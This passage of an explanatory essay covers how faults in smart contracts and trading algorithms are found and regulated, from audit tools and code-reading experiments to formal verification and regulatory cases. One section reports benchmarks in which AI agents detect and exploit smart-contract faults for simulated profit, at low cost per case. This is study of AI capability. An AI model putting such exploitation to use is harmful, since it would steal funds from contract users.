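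The main reason is that the tools check for a fixed list of general mistakes and have no information about what a particular contract is supposed to do. In one contract, the programmer named the wrong account in a line that updated how much one person could spend on another's behalf. The line was valid code, so a reader had to know what the permission was for to see the mistake. Several rounds of auditing missed it before an outsider reported it for a $560,000 reward.

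The 20.5% may understate the share of all faults that tools catch, because developers may have run the tools first and fixed what they found, so those faults never reached Code4rena. But *Smart Contract and DeFi Security Tools* (Chaliasos, Charalambous and colleagues, 2023) found a similar result for 127 real attacks. The tools it studied could check for the type of fault involved in 32 of the attacks and would have detected 11.

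Tools also raise many false alarms. *Empirical Review of Automated Analysis Tools on 47,587 Ethereum Smart Contracts* (Durieux, 2019) ran nine of them on almost every Ethereum contract with published source code, and they flagged 97% as vulnerable. *Why Smart Contracts Reported as Vulnerable Were Not Exploited*, a later study of 136,969 contracts, found that detectors flagged only 4,364, but three-quarters of these were impossible to exploit. Attackers had exploited 66. A developer who receives such warnings is in much the same position as the Knight staff who ignored 97 e-mails.

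Human readers found faults that the tools could not, but few readers found any given fault. In the Code4rena contests, more than half of the faults were each reported by only one participant, and about a quarter by three or more. If one expert reads a contract and finds nothing, the next may still find a serious fault.

### AI agents as auditors and thieves

AI agents are changing how much work it takes to search contracts for faults. EVMBench, a test released by OpenAI and two partners, found that agents could detect up to 45.6% of the faults in a set of contracts and exploit 72.2% of a selected subset. But the faults came from published audit contests, which the models might have seen in training. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, 2026) therefore added 22 real incidents from after every tested model's release. Peng concluded in March that agents reliably caught well-known types of fault and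 did much better when a person gave them context, but could not yet replace human auditors.

*CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2026) tested agents on material from 541 real incidents, using isolated copies of the blockchains as they were at the time. The best scores were 37.5% for detecting the fault, 43.7% for exploiting it and 23.4% for repairing it. The gaps between these scores are hard to interpret because the tasks differ and are marked differently, but it is worrying that repair scored lowest.

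The leading agent in that study made $57.4 million in simulated profit over 200 cases and cost $2.39 per case, less than $500 in all. A real thief would do worse, because every contract in the test was known to be vulnerable and most contracts are not. Still, examining 10,000 contracts at that price would cost about $24,000. The agent used GPT-5.5, and OpenAI has released stronger models since, so the results probably understate what agents can do by December 2026.

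Developers have an advantage before they launch a contract, because they can run the same agents on code that nobody else has seen. After the launch, attackers can search the code at the same cost. Contracts written in 2021 are in the worst position, because their auditors didn't have these agents, which thieves can now use. These benchmarks don't show how many actual thefts have involved AI.

### Thefts that need no fault in the code

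Roughly half of the losses in Beyer's data came from stolen keys, deception and other attacks on people or suppliers. The largest was the theft of more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, in February 2025. Several employees had to approve any change to the contract that held the money, and attackers tricked them into approving a disguised one. Auditors had reviewed the contract, but not the interface through which the employees approved transactions. Even employees who understood the contract's code could have approved the change without knowing what it was.

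The loss figures for 2026 fit this pattern, though firms count differently. EconoTimes' *Third-Quarter Crypto Security Losses Rise 56.2% in One Tally* (2026) reports two estimates for July to September: $1.28 billion over 268 incidents and $1.18 billion over 107. Deutscher's *Hackers steal $6.3B from Binance in biggest-ever crypto heist* (2026) reports that hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance in October, the biggest cryptocurrency theft ever. Binance is a company that holds its customers' coins, so its losses are weak evidence about public trading code.

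November was closer to normal. The security firm PeckShield counted 64 major hacks and $268.8 million in losses, according to CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026). Almost half of the losses came from a French bank, which attackers reached through a service provider. Rivas's *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (2026) reported that another firm, CertiK, arrived at nearly the same total and attributed $207.6 million of it to eleven breaches of wallets, the accounts that hold people's coins. Faults in contracts could therefore have caused at most about a quarter of that month's losses.

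### What outsiders have prevented

When readers catch a fault before it does harm, there is usually no public record, but Code4rena's contests are an exception. In 113 contests over 14 months, participants found the 341 faults mentioned above before the contracts went into use. The developers had offered $6.7 million in prizes, or roughly $20,000 per fault, and the projects held about $2.8 billion. Some of the faults might have been harmless in practice, but this is good evidence that having many independent readers prevents thefts, and private trading firms have no equivalent.

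Attackers had hit only 56 of the 776 projects in the comparison by Zhou and colleagues, although DeFi had grown large only since 2020 and many of the projects were young. Even Balancer's pools worked for years while thieves were free to study them. Surviving for years in public is therefore some evidence that a contract is sound, but weaker evidence than it seems, because attackers keep learning.

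Someone who finds a fault in a smart contract can report it for a reward, known as a bug bounty, or use it to steal. In the first half of 2022, ethical hackers earned $14 million for reporting 16 faults in working contracts, while attackers took over $265 million using 28 others. Zhang and colleagues used their own findings to discover 15 serious faults that put $22.52 million at risk, and received $102,660, less than half a per cent of that amount.

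Outsiders can also help during an attack. AMBCrypto reports that after the Balancer theft, StakeWise, another DeFi project, recovered about $20 million, and the blockchain Berachain got back $12.8 million through a hard fork. Such rescues depend on everyone being able to see the code and follow the money, but thieves can also see one another's attacks. When somebody attacked a fund run by K3 Capital in November 2026, copycats joined in and emptied it within minutes, according to White's *K3 Capital's yield-bearing sBOLD vault drained in flash loan attack*.

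Some developers go further and use formal verification. A proof can rule out whole classes of bugs, but it covers only the properties that someone thought to specify. Compound, a large lending contract, lost more than $80 million because of an error in its interest calculation that nine audits and a formal proof had not caught.

### Faults that nobody can repair

When engineers at an ordinary trading firm find a dangerous fault, they can switch the program off and repair it without telling anyone, which avoids nearly all of the loss the fault could have caused. Finding a fault is worth much less if nobody can pause or change the contract. Announcing it warns users to withdraw their money but also shows thieves where to look, as may have happened at The DAO. Keeping quiet leaves the money at risk, because someone else may find the fault. The remaining option is to take the money before a thief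 does and return it, which requires speed, skill and legal advice.

Many developers therefore build in an emergency pause, which helps only if somebody uses it quickly. Of the victims Zhou and colleagues studied, 87 had a pause function. Of those, 51 used it within 48 hours, and only one within the first hour. K3 Capital took 40 minutes, which was fast by comparison but still too late. The Balancer theft took just over an hour.

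Defenders may have more time to act before a theft than during it. In 56% of the attacks, the thief put a program on the blockchain and used it in a later transaction. The program was public in between, often for about an hour, so defenders could in theory have read it and worked out its purpose. In 2022 Zhou and colleagues knew of no tool that did this fast enough. Faster AI agents could make it practical, but attackers can avoid early detection by deploying and using the program in a single transaction.

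The ability to pause a contract also creates a risk, because somebody must hold the key that controls it. Stolen keys caused the largest share of losses in Beyer's data, 24.4% of the total. Developers who make a contract unchangeable are partly protecting users from the developers themselves and from anyone who steals their keys. Trail of Bits recommends compromises such as limits on how fast money can leave, compulsory delays, and "pause guardians". A key that can only pause a contract is much less useful to a thief than one that can also move the money.

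## How often people find faults by reading

An auditor who reads a smart contract and finds nothing cannot tell how much they missed, because nobody has a complete list of the contract's faults. In an experiment, researchers can list the faults beforehand and count how many each reader finds.

### Code reading against testing

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, gave 74 people short programs to check. The four programs were 145 to 365 lines long and contained 34 known faults in total. Programmers had made most of the faults by accident, and the researchers added others. The participants were 42 students at the University of Maryland and 32 professionals from NASA and one of its contractors, who wrote software for satellite ground stations.

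Each person checked three programs and used a different method for each:

- **Code reading.** The reader had the specification and the source code but could not run the program. They worked out what each small block did, combined these descriptions into a description of the whole program, and compared it with the specification.
- **Functional testing.** The tester had the specification and could run the program, but did not see the source. They chose inputs and looked for wrong outputs.
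- **Structural testing.** The tester used the source to choose inputs that would make every statement run at least once. Only then did they receive the specification and check the outputs against it.

The professionals did best by reading:

| Method | Faults found per program | Faults found per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Code reading | 5.09 | 3.33 |
| Functional testing | 4.47 | 1.84 |
| Structural testing | 3.25 | 1.82 |

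Their programs contained about nine faults on average, so the readers found somewhat more than half. This result surprised the professionals, who had thought functional testing worked best. But in one group of students, reading did only about as well as functional testing, and in the other the three methods did not differ significantly. Earlier experiments by other researchers also gave conflicting results, and in one of them reading was inferior.

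The researchers supplied the code without comments, which made it harder to read than usual. Other conditions made reading much easier. The programs were a few pages long, each came with a specification, and the readers knew that their only job was to find faults. An engineer who reviews a change to a large order router has none of these advantages, so half is probably too high an estimate for one person reading real trading code.

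Averaged across the three methods, the professionals believed they had found 75% of the faults when they had found about 50%. Code readers who found more faults also tended to give higher estimates (the correlation was 0.79), but functional testers' estimates were unrelated to how many they found.

Reading and testing also tended to catch different faults. Readers found almost half of the faults in the connections between parts of a program, while testers found less than a third. Functional testers found two-thirds of the faults in control flow, which determines which steps run and when they stop, while readers found about 43%. Knight's moved counter caused a control-flow fault that kept a loop running forever, so the retest that Knight skipped might have had a better chance of catching it than a second reader.

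Adding readers should help. If each reader independently has a probability *p* of finding a particular fault, then the chance that *n* readers all miss it is

(1 − *p*)^*n*

If each reader has a 50% chance of finding a fault, ten independent readers will all miss it about one time in a thousand. If the chance is 5%, ten readers will all miss it 60% of the time, and it takes 45 readers to bring that down to 10%. In the smart-contract contests, more than half of the faults were each reported by only one participant, which suggests that a reader's chance of finding the faults that matter is often low. Real readers also aren't independent, because they have had similar training and tend to overlook the same things, as Balancer's auditors did when most of their industry thought rounding errors were harmless.

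### The one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms

Many people who can see a rule are trying to do a job other than finding its faults, such as deciding whether to accept the program's answer.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, studied this situation in four experiments with about 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York with the help of a statistical model. The model had learned its numbers from past sales, so it was not rule-based in origin, but its simplest version was short enough to read at a glance:

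predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet + a constant

Some participants saw this formula and others saw only its predictions. Other groups saw a version that used eight facts about each apartment, again with or without the formula. All the groups saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference between them came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the short formula were the best at working out what the model would predict, so being able to read the model helped them foresee its behavior in this narrow sense. But they made no better use of its predictions for ordinary apartments.

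The researchers then showed everyone an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, far more than they are likely to be worth in such a small home. People who could see the formula stayed closer to this inflated price than people who could not.

The second experiment repeated the first with prices scaled down to typical American levels, and the result was the same. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. In the fourth, some participants saw a warning that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. People who saw the formula again did worse without the warning, but did about as well as the others when they had it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think people paid less attention to the apartment because the formula gave them too much to look at.

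The participants were members of the public who were paid between $1 and $2.50 and had no particular reason to suspect the model. Engineers might do better. The experiments also covered only one kind of model, and the three-bathroom apartment was invented. The result is still a good reason to doubt that showing a program's rules to the person who approves its decisions will help that person catch mistakes.

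The researchers had used the formula to look for faults. They noticed the large number attached to bathrooms and made up an apartment to exploit it. They point out that this would have been harder with a model they could not read. The formula therefore helped people who set out to break the model, although it hindered those who consulted it while pricing apartments. A firm that wants to benefit from readable code should probably pay somebody to attack it, and warn the staff who supervise live trading when conditions are unusual.

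### What Rice's theorem rules out

People miss many faults when they read programs, and no machine can check every program for them without error. According to Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Rice proved in 1953, no procedure can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether the program's behaviour has a given property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which either every program has or none has.

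An example shows why. Suppose a company sells a checker that reads any trading program and always answers correctly whether the program could ever sell more than the customer ordered. Take any calculation *Q* that sends no orders itself, and put it into this program:

```
1  run Q
2  sell twice what the customer ordered
```

Line 2 runs only if *Q* finishes, so the checker's answer would also reveal whether *Q* finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every *Q*, which means the checker cannot exist. Similar arguments rule out a checker for any other non-trivial property of what programs do.

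The theorem rules out a procedure that handles every program and always gives the right answer. It does not rule out a tool that sometimes answers "don't know" or raises false alarms, as the tools for checking smart contracts do. Programmers can also write in a restricted language in which every loop must end, which makes some properties easy to check. (Strictly, the theorem applies to computers with unlimited memory. On a real one, a checker could in principle examine every possible state, but there are far too many.)

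Nor does the theorem prevent anyone from proving something about a particular program. The five-line algorithm from the beginning, which sells $60 million at $1 million a minute, is a good example. Let *sold* be the amount sold so far, in millions of dollars, and *left* the amount still to sell. Then

*sold* + *left* = 60

At the start, *sold* is 0 and *left* is 60, so they add up to 60. Each pass through the loop adds 1 to *sold* and takes 1 from *left*, so the total stays the same. The loop stops when *left* reaches 0, when *sold* must be 60. The program therefore never sells more than 60, whatever the market does.

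This is a complete proof, and no amount of testing could give the same certainty. But it assumes that the line meant to sell $1 million sells exactly that amount, and it doesn't cover the price.

### A machine that checks trading rules

Formal verification applies this kind of reasoning to larger programs. A person states a property precisely, and a computer either proves that it always holds or looks for a counterexample, a case in which the property fails.

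Ignatovich and Passmore (2015), in *Case Study*, tried this on a dark pool, a private trading venue that does not display its orders, run by the Swiss bank UBS. UBS had just paid $14 million to settle SEC charges. Among other things, the venue had accepted orders priced in fractions of a cent, which let some traders get ahead of others by offering a trivially better price.

Ignatovich and Passmore translated UBS's public description of the venue into about 800 lines of code for their verification tool, Imandra. Before they could check the issues the SEC had raised, the tool objected to the rules for ranking orders. It took less than two seconds to find three orders, all at the same price, that the venue could not put in a consistent sequence:

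| Order | Type | Time received | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | ordinary | 237 | any |
| B | conditional | 237 | larger than C |
| C | conditional | 236 | smaller than B |

A conditional order here is an expression of interest, which the venue follows up with an invitation to trade. Order A is an ordinary order, and B and C are conditional. A goes ahead of B because they arrived at the same time and ordinary orders win ties. B goes ahead of C because the larger of two conditional orders has priority. But C goes ahead of A because it arrived earlier, so none of the three comes first.

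Each of these rules is reasonable, and a person who checked them by comparing two orders at a time would find nothing wrong, because the contradiction appears only with three. A careful reader could easily miss this fault, but can understand it in a minute once somebody points it out.

UBS's venue may not have had the fault. Ignatovich and Passmore had not seen its code and relied on their own reading of the English description, which they called ambiguous. UBS may have meant the rule about size to apply only to the invitations. They were also promoting their product, in a competition that UBS ran and that they won. Imandra has published the model as runnable code beside the wording it came from, so readers can judge the translation.

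A person also has to interpret any counterexample the tool finds. Ignatovich and Passmore also checked whether an order with an equal or better price always trades first, all else being equal. The tool found a case where it did not. The cause was an option in UBS's description that clients could choose for themselves, so the property was too strict and the venue was behaving as described.

A property can also be too weak, which is more dangerous because the proof then succeeds. A proof that the venue never accepts prices in fractions of a cent would cover infinitely many combinations of orders, but it would not show that the ranking of orders was circular. Nobody had set out to look for that fault. The tool reported it while Ignatovich and Passmore were still entering the rules, because a circular ranking cannot be used to sort orders.

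The live system may also differ from the design, as Knight's eighth server did. *Formal Verification of Financial Infrastructure with Imandra* (Passmore, 2024) therefore treats verification as one of four jobs, along with writing the model, testing the real system against it, and auditing live trading for differences. Imandra similarly recommended that IEX, an American trading venue, run each day's trading data through the design it had disclosed to the SEC and report any differences.

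For some venues, an outsider can do this check without seeing the venue's code. *Verified Double Sided Auctions for Financial Markets* (2021) covers auctions in which everyone trades at one price. It proves that if an auction respects everyone's price limits, gives priority fairly and trades as much as possible, there is only one correct total quantity traded for each order. A checker can calculate these totals with a proven program and compare them with the exchange's. If any total differs, the exchange has broken the rules. The proofs took about 12,000 lines of code, but they only have to be done once, and the checker has been run on data from a real exchange. The method works because each total has a single right answer, which is not true of decisions such as how fast a fund should sell $4 billion of futures in a volatile market.

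### AXA Rosenberg and Two Sigma

Finding a fault does not ensure that a firm will repair it. In two SEC cases against investment managers, problems remained for months or years after employees learned of them.

AXA Rosenberg invested institutions' money using a computer model that made decisions largely without human involvement. One part of the model rated companies, another estimated risks, and a third, the optimiser, weighed the ratings against the risks to recommend a portfolio. In April 2007 two programmers made a mistake with units when they connected a new version of the risk model to the optimiser, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Barr M. Rosenberg* (2011). Some risk figures arrived as percentages and others as decimals, and the code failed to convert some of the decimals. A risk of 5% could arrive as 0.05, which the optimiser would treat as 0.05%. The optimiser therefore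 gave far too little weight to risks that many shares have in common, such as trouble in a whole industry.

Nobody noticed the fault for 26 months. A second programmer who read the connecting code might well have spotted it, since mixed units are a familiar mistake. But according to Cadwalader's *Quantitative Investment Models and Compliance Policies and Procedures* (2011), the firm tested the new risk model without independently checking the programmers' work. Only the firm's co-founder, Barr Rosenberg, and a small group of trusted employees had full access to the code.

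In June 2009 an employee working on the next version compared its results with the existing one's, saw something unexpected and traced it to the missing conversion. The employee wanted to fix it immediately, but Rosenberg, who had written the original model, decided to wait for the new version and told the others to keep quiet. In October he told the board that he was "not aware of significant" mistakes.

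The firm repaired the model between September and early November, but clients did not learn of the fault until April 2010, after SEC examiners arrived. The fault affected more than 600 portfolios and cost them about $217 million. The firm and its affiliates repaid the losses and agreed to a $25 million penalty (SEC, 2011). Rosenberg paid $2.5 million and accepted a lifetime ban from the industry, without admitting or denying the findings.

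The SEC wanted managers like AXA Rosenberg to involve their compliance staff in developing such models. Cadwalader, a law firm that advises investment managers, doubted that compliance staff had the skills to contribute. That doubt is fair when it comes to reading the code, but compliance staff don't need to understand an optimiser to ask whether a second programmer has checked it, or to make sure that an employee who finds a fault can report it to someone other than the person who wrote the model.

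Employees at Two Sigma, a large hedge fund manager in New York, could change its trading models without approval, Investment Executive reported. Staff had recognised the problem by March 2019, but the firm did not address it until August 2023, according to Newsfile's *SEC Charges Two Sigma for Failing to Address Known Vulnerabilities in its Investment Models*. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. Two Sigma repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts affected, and in January 2025 agreed to pay $90 million in penalties.

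The SEC later accused a former employee, Jian Wu, of secretly manipulating at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023 to obtain millions of dollars in pay (FX News Group, *SEC charges quantitative model developer with defrauding Two Sigma*, 2025). If the allegation is true, the manipulation began more than two and a half years after staff identified the weakness. Anyone who read the approved version of a model after it was altered would not have seen the version Two Sigma was using.

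The two delays had different causes. Rosenberg had a personal reason to hide the mistake, because his reputation depended on the model. At Two Sigma, the weakness had caused no known loss when staff first reported it, and such problems are easy to keep postponing.

### AI readers and the backlog of repairs

AI agents have made it much easier to find faults in software. Researchers had recorded more than 100,000 security flaws in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so most of these flaws do no known harm, but the number exploited has roughly doubled along with the total.

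Repairs have not kept up with discoveries everywhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers VulnCheck's review of a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had found with its models. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of those reports may have been recent, and some repairs may not have been listed yet. Companies with large engineering teams can fix flaws faster. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October 2026 alone, more than in any earlier full year.

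These figures are for general software, and trading firms do not publish theirs. A firm that ran the same agents on its own trading code would probably get a long list of possible faults, and its engineers would have to decide which ones could lose money. They could easily rank a fault like Balancer's rounding error near the bottom.

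## What regulators and courts did with access to code

AXA Rosenberg's programmers could read their model at any time, but a regulator has to ask a firm for its code, and the firm may object. In the United States, a dispute over how the futures regulator may request trading code ran from 2015 to 2020, when the regulator gave up. European and Indian regulators mostly ask for information other than code, such as a description of what an algorithm does or a label on each order it sends.

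### Regulation AT

In December 2015 the CFTC unanimously proposed a set of rules called Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. Among other things, automated trading firms would have to keep all the code they used in live trading and a record of who made each important change, when and why. CFTC staff would be able to inspect the code without a subpoena, as they inspect other business records.

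Many firms feared that the government would collect everyone's code in one place, where hackers could steal it. One software company wondered whether Microsoft would have to disclose Excel's source code, since traders build formulas in it. The CFTC replied in its revised proposal, *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), that it had never wanted to collect code centrally or have routine access to it. It wanted firms to preserve their code so that its staff could investigate market disruptions.

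Under the revision, the commissioners would have to approve every request. Investigators who suspected an offence would use a subpoena, while staff looking into unusual trading could use a new procedure, the "special call". Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, called the approval requirement "a significant departure from our standard practice", according to Mondaq, because staff could normally see such records without asking the commissioners. The CFTC also narrowed the rules to cover about 120 firms, down from an estimated 420.

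The futures industry association FIA (2016) reported that the commissioners voted two to one to publish the revision for comment. The dissenter, Giancarlo (2016), pointed out in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* that the CFTC could already obtain source code with a subpoena. The disagreement was about whether the code's owner could contest a demand for it. A firm that receives a subpoena can challenge its scope and timing or claim legal privilege, but the special call gave firms no such opportunity. The special call wouldn't have been faster either, since both procedures needed a vote of the commissioners. The rule also didn't stop staff who obtained code this way from passing it to the enforcement division.

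Giancarlo also doubted that the government could keep the code safe. Hackers had recently taken 21.5 million personnel records from a federal agency. A week before the vote, a banking regulator disclosed that a former employee had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives and could not find the drives. Giancarlo wanted the rule to let inspectors read code only at the firm's premises or on computers without an internet connection. The CFTC mentioned both as possibilities in its explanation of the rule but left them out of the rule. That seems a mistake, since many firms had raised the same worry.

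These objections were mostly about property and security, and they apply less strongly to the requirement to preserve code. Even the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and opposed much of the proposal, accepted that firms should keep their code and a record of changes to it.

### Log files and settings

Some firms argued that the code would be of little use to the CFTC, because its staff would not understand it or because code without context could not show why a program had gone wrong. But Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, called the code provisions the most important part of the proposal, arguing that regulators could not be expected to reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone.

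At a CFTC meeting in June 2016, people from trading firms described how they investigate problems. The speaker from KCG Holdings, the company formed by Knight's merger with GETCO, would start with the log files, where a program records what it does. The logs might show that the incoming data was wrong, that a safety control had misfired or that the algorithm itself was at fault. KCG might ask a developer to go through the code, but only after checking the logs. A speaker from Optiver would also look in the logs for whatever had triggered an order, such as a person, a piece of market data, a changed setting or the source code.

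The CFTC took this advice. Its revised proposal covered logs and defined source code to include configuration files and parameters, such as limits on the size, price and duration of orders. Firms would have to keep all of this for five years.

The percent-of-volume program from 2010 shows why settings and logs matter as well as source code. Suppose the source includes a line that stops selling below a minimum price, but the trader leaves the minimum blank. An inspector with only the source would conclude that the program takes price into account. The settings would show that it did not that day, and the logs would show the volume it was responding to each minute.

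However, the proposal required firms to keep logs only if they already produced them in the ordinary course of business. An inspector might therefore find very little at firms with poor logging, which are also more likely to need inspecting.

Many firms also trade with software they did not write. The vendor Trading Technologies told the CFTC that it did not let customers see its source code, and ABN AMRO, a bank that handles other firms' trades, said customers would not want to see it. The CFTC proposed that such a firm could rely on a certificate from its vendor about testing, after making its own enquiries, but would still be responsible for producing the vendor's code if the CFTC asked. Giancarlo objected that the firm had no control over that code, and vendors had already said they would not hand it over.

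### The withdrawal in 2020

In June 2020 the CFTC voted three to two to withdraw its proposed Regulation AT. It rejected requiring firms to disclose source code without a subpoena, making more trading firms register, and imposing detailed lists of controls. The chairman, Heath Tarbert, argued that the proposal wrongly treated automated trading as riskier than other electronic trading, and that a list of controls written in 2015 would soon be out of date.

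In December 2020, the CFTC adopted the replacement, three short principles for exchanges, none of which concerns source code. An exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply automatic risk controls to every electronic order, and must tell the CFTC about significant disruptions.

Commissioner Brian Quintenz supported the principles partly because he believed that every exchange already met them. Rostin Behnam, who voted against both the principles and the withdrawal, saw this as the problem and asked whether the CFTC was doing anything more than "creating a box to check". He also thought the wording was so vague that the CFTC could later interpret it to mean almost anything. He suggested that firmer rules might prevent events like those of autumn 2019, when trading programs increased the flow of data in Eurodollar futures (contracts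 on US dollar interest rates) about tenfold. The exchange responded by raising its penalties and disconnecting repeat offenders, but a limit on messages might have stopped the increase at the start.

Dan Berkovitz voted to publish the principles but against withdrawing Regulation AT. He conceded that parts of it "may have been a bridge too far" but wanted the CFTC to keep working on the rest. His position was reasonable on code preservation, because the withdrawal also dropped a requirement to preserve code that some critics of the package had been willing to accept. A subpoena is of little use if the firm has not kept the version that was running.

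Regulation AT would probably not have prevented many failures even if the CFTC had adopted it. The agency did not plan to read code before firms used it, and it never proposed to approve algorithms. At most, its staff would have been better able to explain failures after they happened.

### Descriptions instead of code in Europe

Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms, covers algorithmic trading. A national regulator may ask a firm to describe its trading strategies and give details of its system's settings and limits, its main risk controls and its testing. High-frequency traders must also keep chronological records of every order, cancellation, trade and quote. Article 17 doesn't mention source code, but regulators may at any time ask for "further information" about a firm's algorithms and systems, which might include it.

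A more detailed technical standard, RTS 6, requires firms to assess their own compliance each year and write a validation report, which senior managers must approve. Firms must correct any deficiencies the report identifies. The chapter on *General Organisational Requirements* requires risk and compliance staff to have enough knowledge of the algorithms, and enough authority, to challenge the people who run them when trading becomes disorderly or looks abusive.

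A description is much quicker to read than code, and a regulator with a small staff can compare descriptions from dozens of firms. But a description records what the firm believes about its program. If a regulator had asked Knight to describe its order router just before its accident, Knight would presumably have written that the router stops sending child orders once the parent order is full. This was true of only seven of its eight servers. To catch the problem, the regulator would have had to request something that forced Knight to check the servers, such as evidence that all eight ran the same code.

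The UK kept these rules when it left the EU, and its financial regulator, the FCA, described how it uses them in its *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025). Staff examined ten firms that trade with their own money. They read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents, requested further data and held meetings. The published method does not mention reading source code.

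The reviewers found that all ten firms had adequate automatic checks on orders, and most had a complete inventory of their algorithms. The best inventories listed each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner, the people allowed to operate it and the markets where it traded. But at some firms the compliance staff did not understand the algorithms well enough to question how they traded. Other firms had outdated policies, tested against too few market conditions or used outside algorithms without a good technical understanding of how the supplier had developed them.

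The FCA did not need access to code to find these weaknesses, which are the kinds that let Knight's accident happen. But a review of documents can't show whether an algorithm contains a fault, and the FCA's findings do not include how many did. According to the FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, the regulator asked two of the firms for attestations, formal statements meant to ensure that they made the necessary improvements. It had sent no further data requests by September 2025.

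In February 2026 ESMA published non-binding guidance on the same rules. Much of it is about changes to algorithms, which firms must approve, record and test if they are material. ESMA suggests retesting after changes to an algorithm's decision rules, its data feeds or the markets where it trades, and after retraining any part that learns from data. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested change. Knight moved the counter in 2005, which would probably have counted as a material change under this guidance, but only if somebody had realised that the move affected Power Peg.

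ESMA's guidance also covers AI, which neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions. According to the law firm Linklaters, trading firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. CMS, another law firm, comments in *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* that many AI tools may not be explainable in this way. The EU's AI Act does not class trading as a high-risk use, so it places fairly light additional duties on trading firms.

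### Labels on orders in Germany and India

Regulators can also require firms to label their orders. Under a German law of 2013, traders have to mark every order that an algorithm generates and identify the algorithm. The EU later introduced similar identifiers. A supervisor who sees a suspicious series of orders can use the labels to tell whether they came from the same program and then ask the firm about it, though the labels don't show how the program works. The investigators of the 2010 flash crash could sort trades by account but had no such labels to separate the programs within an account.

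Labels are useful only if firms agree on what counts as one algorithm, and ESMA reported in 2026 that they do not. Some firms treat trading in many products and markets as a single strategy, while others claim to have thousands of strategies. Supervisors therefore still struggle to identify which algorithm caused disorderly trading, especially when a firm runs several at once. ESMA now proposes that each strategy have a defined objective and observable behaviour that supervisors can distinguish from that of other strategies.

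In February 2025, India's market regulator, SEBI, issued a circular on algorithms for retail investors that requires every algorithmic order to carry an identifier from the exchange. The circular calls an algorithm a "white box" if its logic is disclosed and users can replicate it, and a "black box" if users do not know the logic and cannot replicate it. Anyone who provides a black box must register as a research analyst, keep a detailed research report on each algorithm, and register the algorithm again if its logic changes. SEBI postponed the start more than once and required all brokers to comply from April 2026.

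SEBI calls an algorithm a "black box" if the seller keeps its logic secret from customers. It need not be a trained model that nobody understands, and a ten-line program qualifies even if the seller can read every line. The distinction makes sense as consumer protection, because customers who cannot examine a strategy depend on the seller's honesty, but it is a poor guide to how much damage an algorithm could do to a market. The selling rule of 2010 was simple enough that it would have counted as a white box had the broker disclosed it, and investors in XIV could work out its daily trade with a calculator.

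### Coscia and Athena

Courts and enforcement agencies have had more success with code, or at least with evidence of how people designed it. Michael Coscia, a futures trader in New Jersey, was the first person convicted under a 2010 US law against spoofing. In 2011 Coscia used two programs that worked in roughly the following way:

1. To buy cheaply, the program placed a small buy order below the current price.
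2. It then placed large sell orders, which made other traders think the price was about to fall.
3. When they lowered their prices, somebody filled the small buy order.
4. The program cancelled the large sell orders and repeated the process in the other direction, to sell at a higher price.

The whole cycle could take less than a second.

Prosecutors had to prove that Coscia meant to cancel the large orders when he placed them, which is difficult to do from trading records alone because honest traders also cancel most of their orders. But the programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy". Park's program cancelled the large orders after a set time, usually milliseconds, or as soon as the small order filled completely, or if anyone began to fill one of the large orders. The last condition makes little sense for a trader who wants the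 large orders to trade.

A jury convicted Coscia in 2015. A federal appeals court upheld the verdict in *United States v. Coscia* (2017), relying on both the program's design and the trading records. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders had filled about 36% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. That difference is striking by itself, but the program's design made an innocent explanation much harder to argue.

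The SEC brought a similar case in 2014 against Athena Capital Research, a high-frequency trading firm in New York. Nasdaq sets each share's closing price in an auction, and shortly before the close it announces whether there are more buyers or sellers. Athena committed to take the other side of an imbalance in the auction. Then, in the last two seconds of trading, a program it called "Gravy" sent a rapid series of orders that pushed the price in Athena's favour. Internal e-mails showed that staff knew this and adjusted the program to increase the effect. Athena paid $1 million without admitting or denying the findings.

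In both cases investigators wanted to know what people had intended. A hand-written program is good evidence of intention, because somebody had to decide on each rule and usually had to explain it to a programmer. Those explanations are often in plain English, which helps. Park's testimony and Athena's e-mails probably persuaded people as much as any line of code did.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

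After the flash crash, US regulators put more effort into collecting records of orders than into obtaining code. Their inquiry had taken nearly five months, partly because no single database covered all the places where shares trade. In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges to build one, the Consolidated Audit Trail. It records when a broker receives or creates each order for US shares and share options, and every later change, transfer, fill or cancellation.

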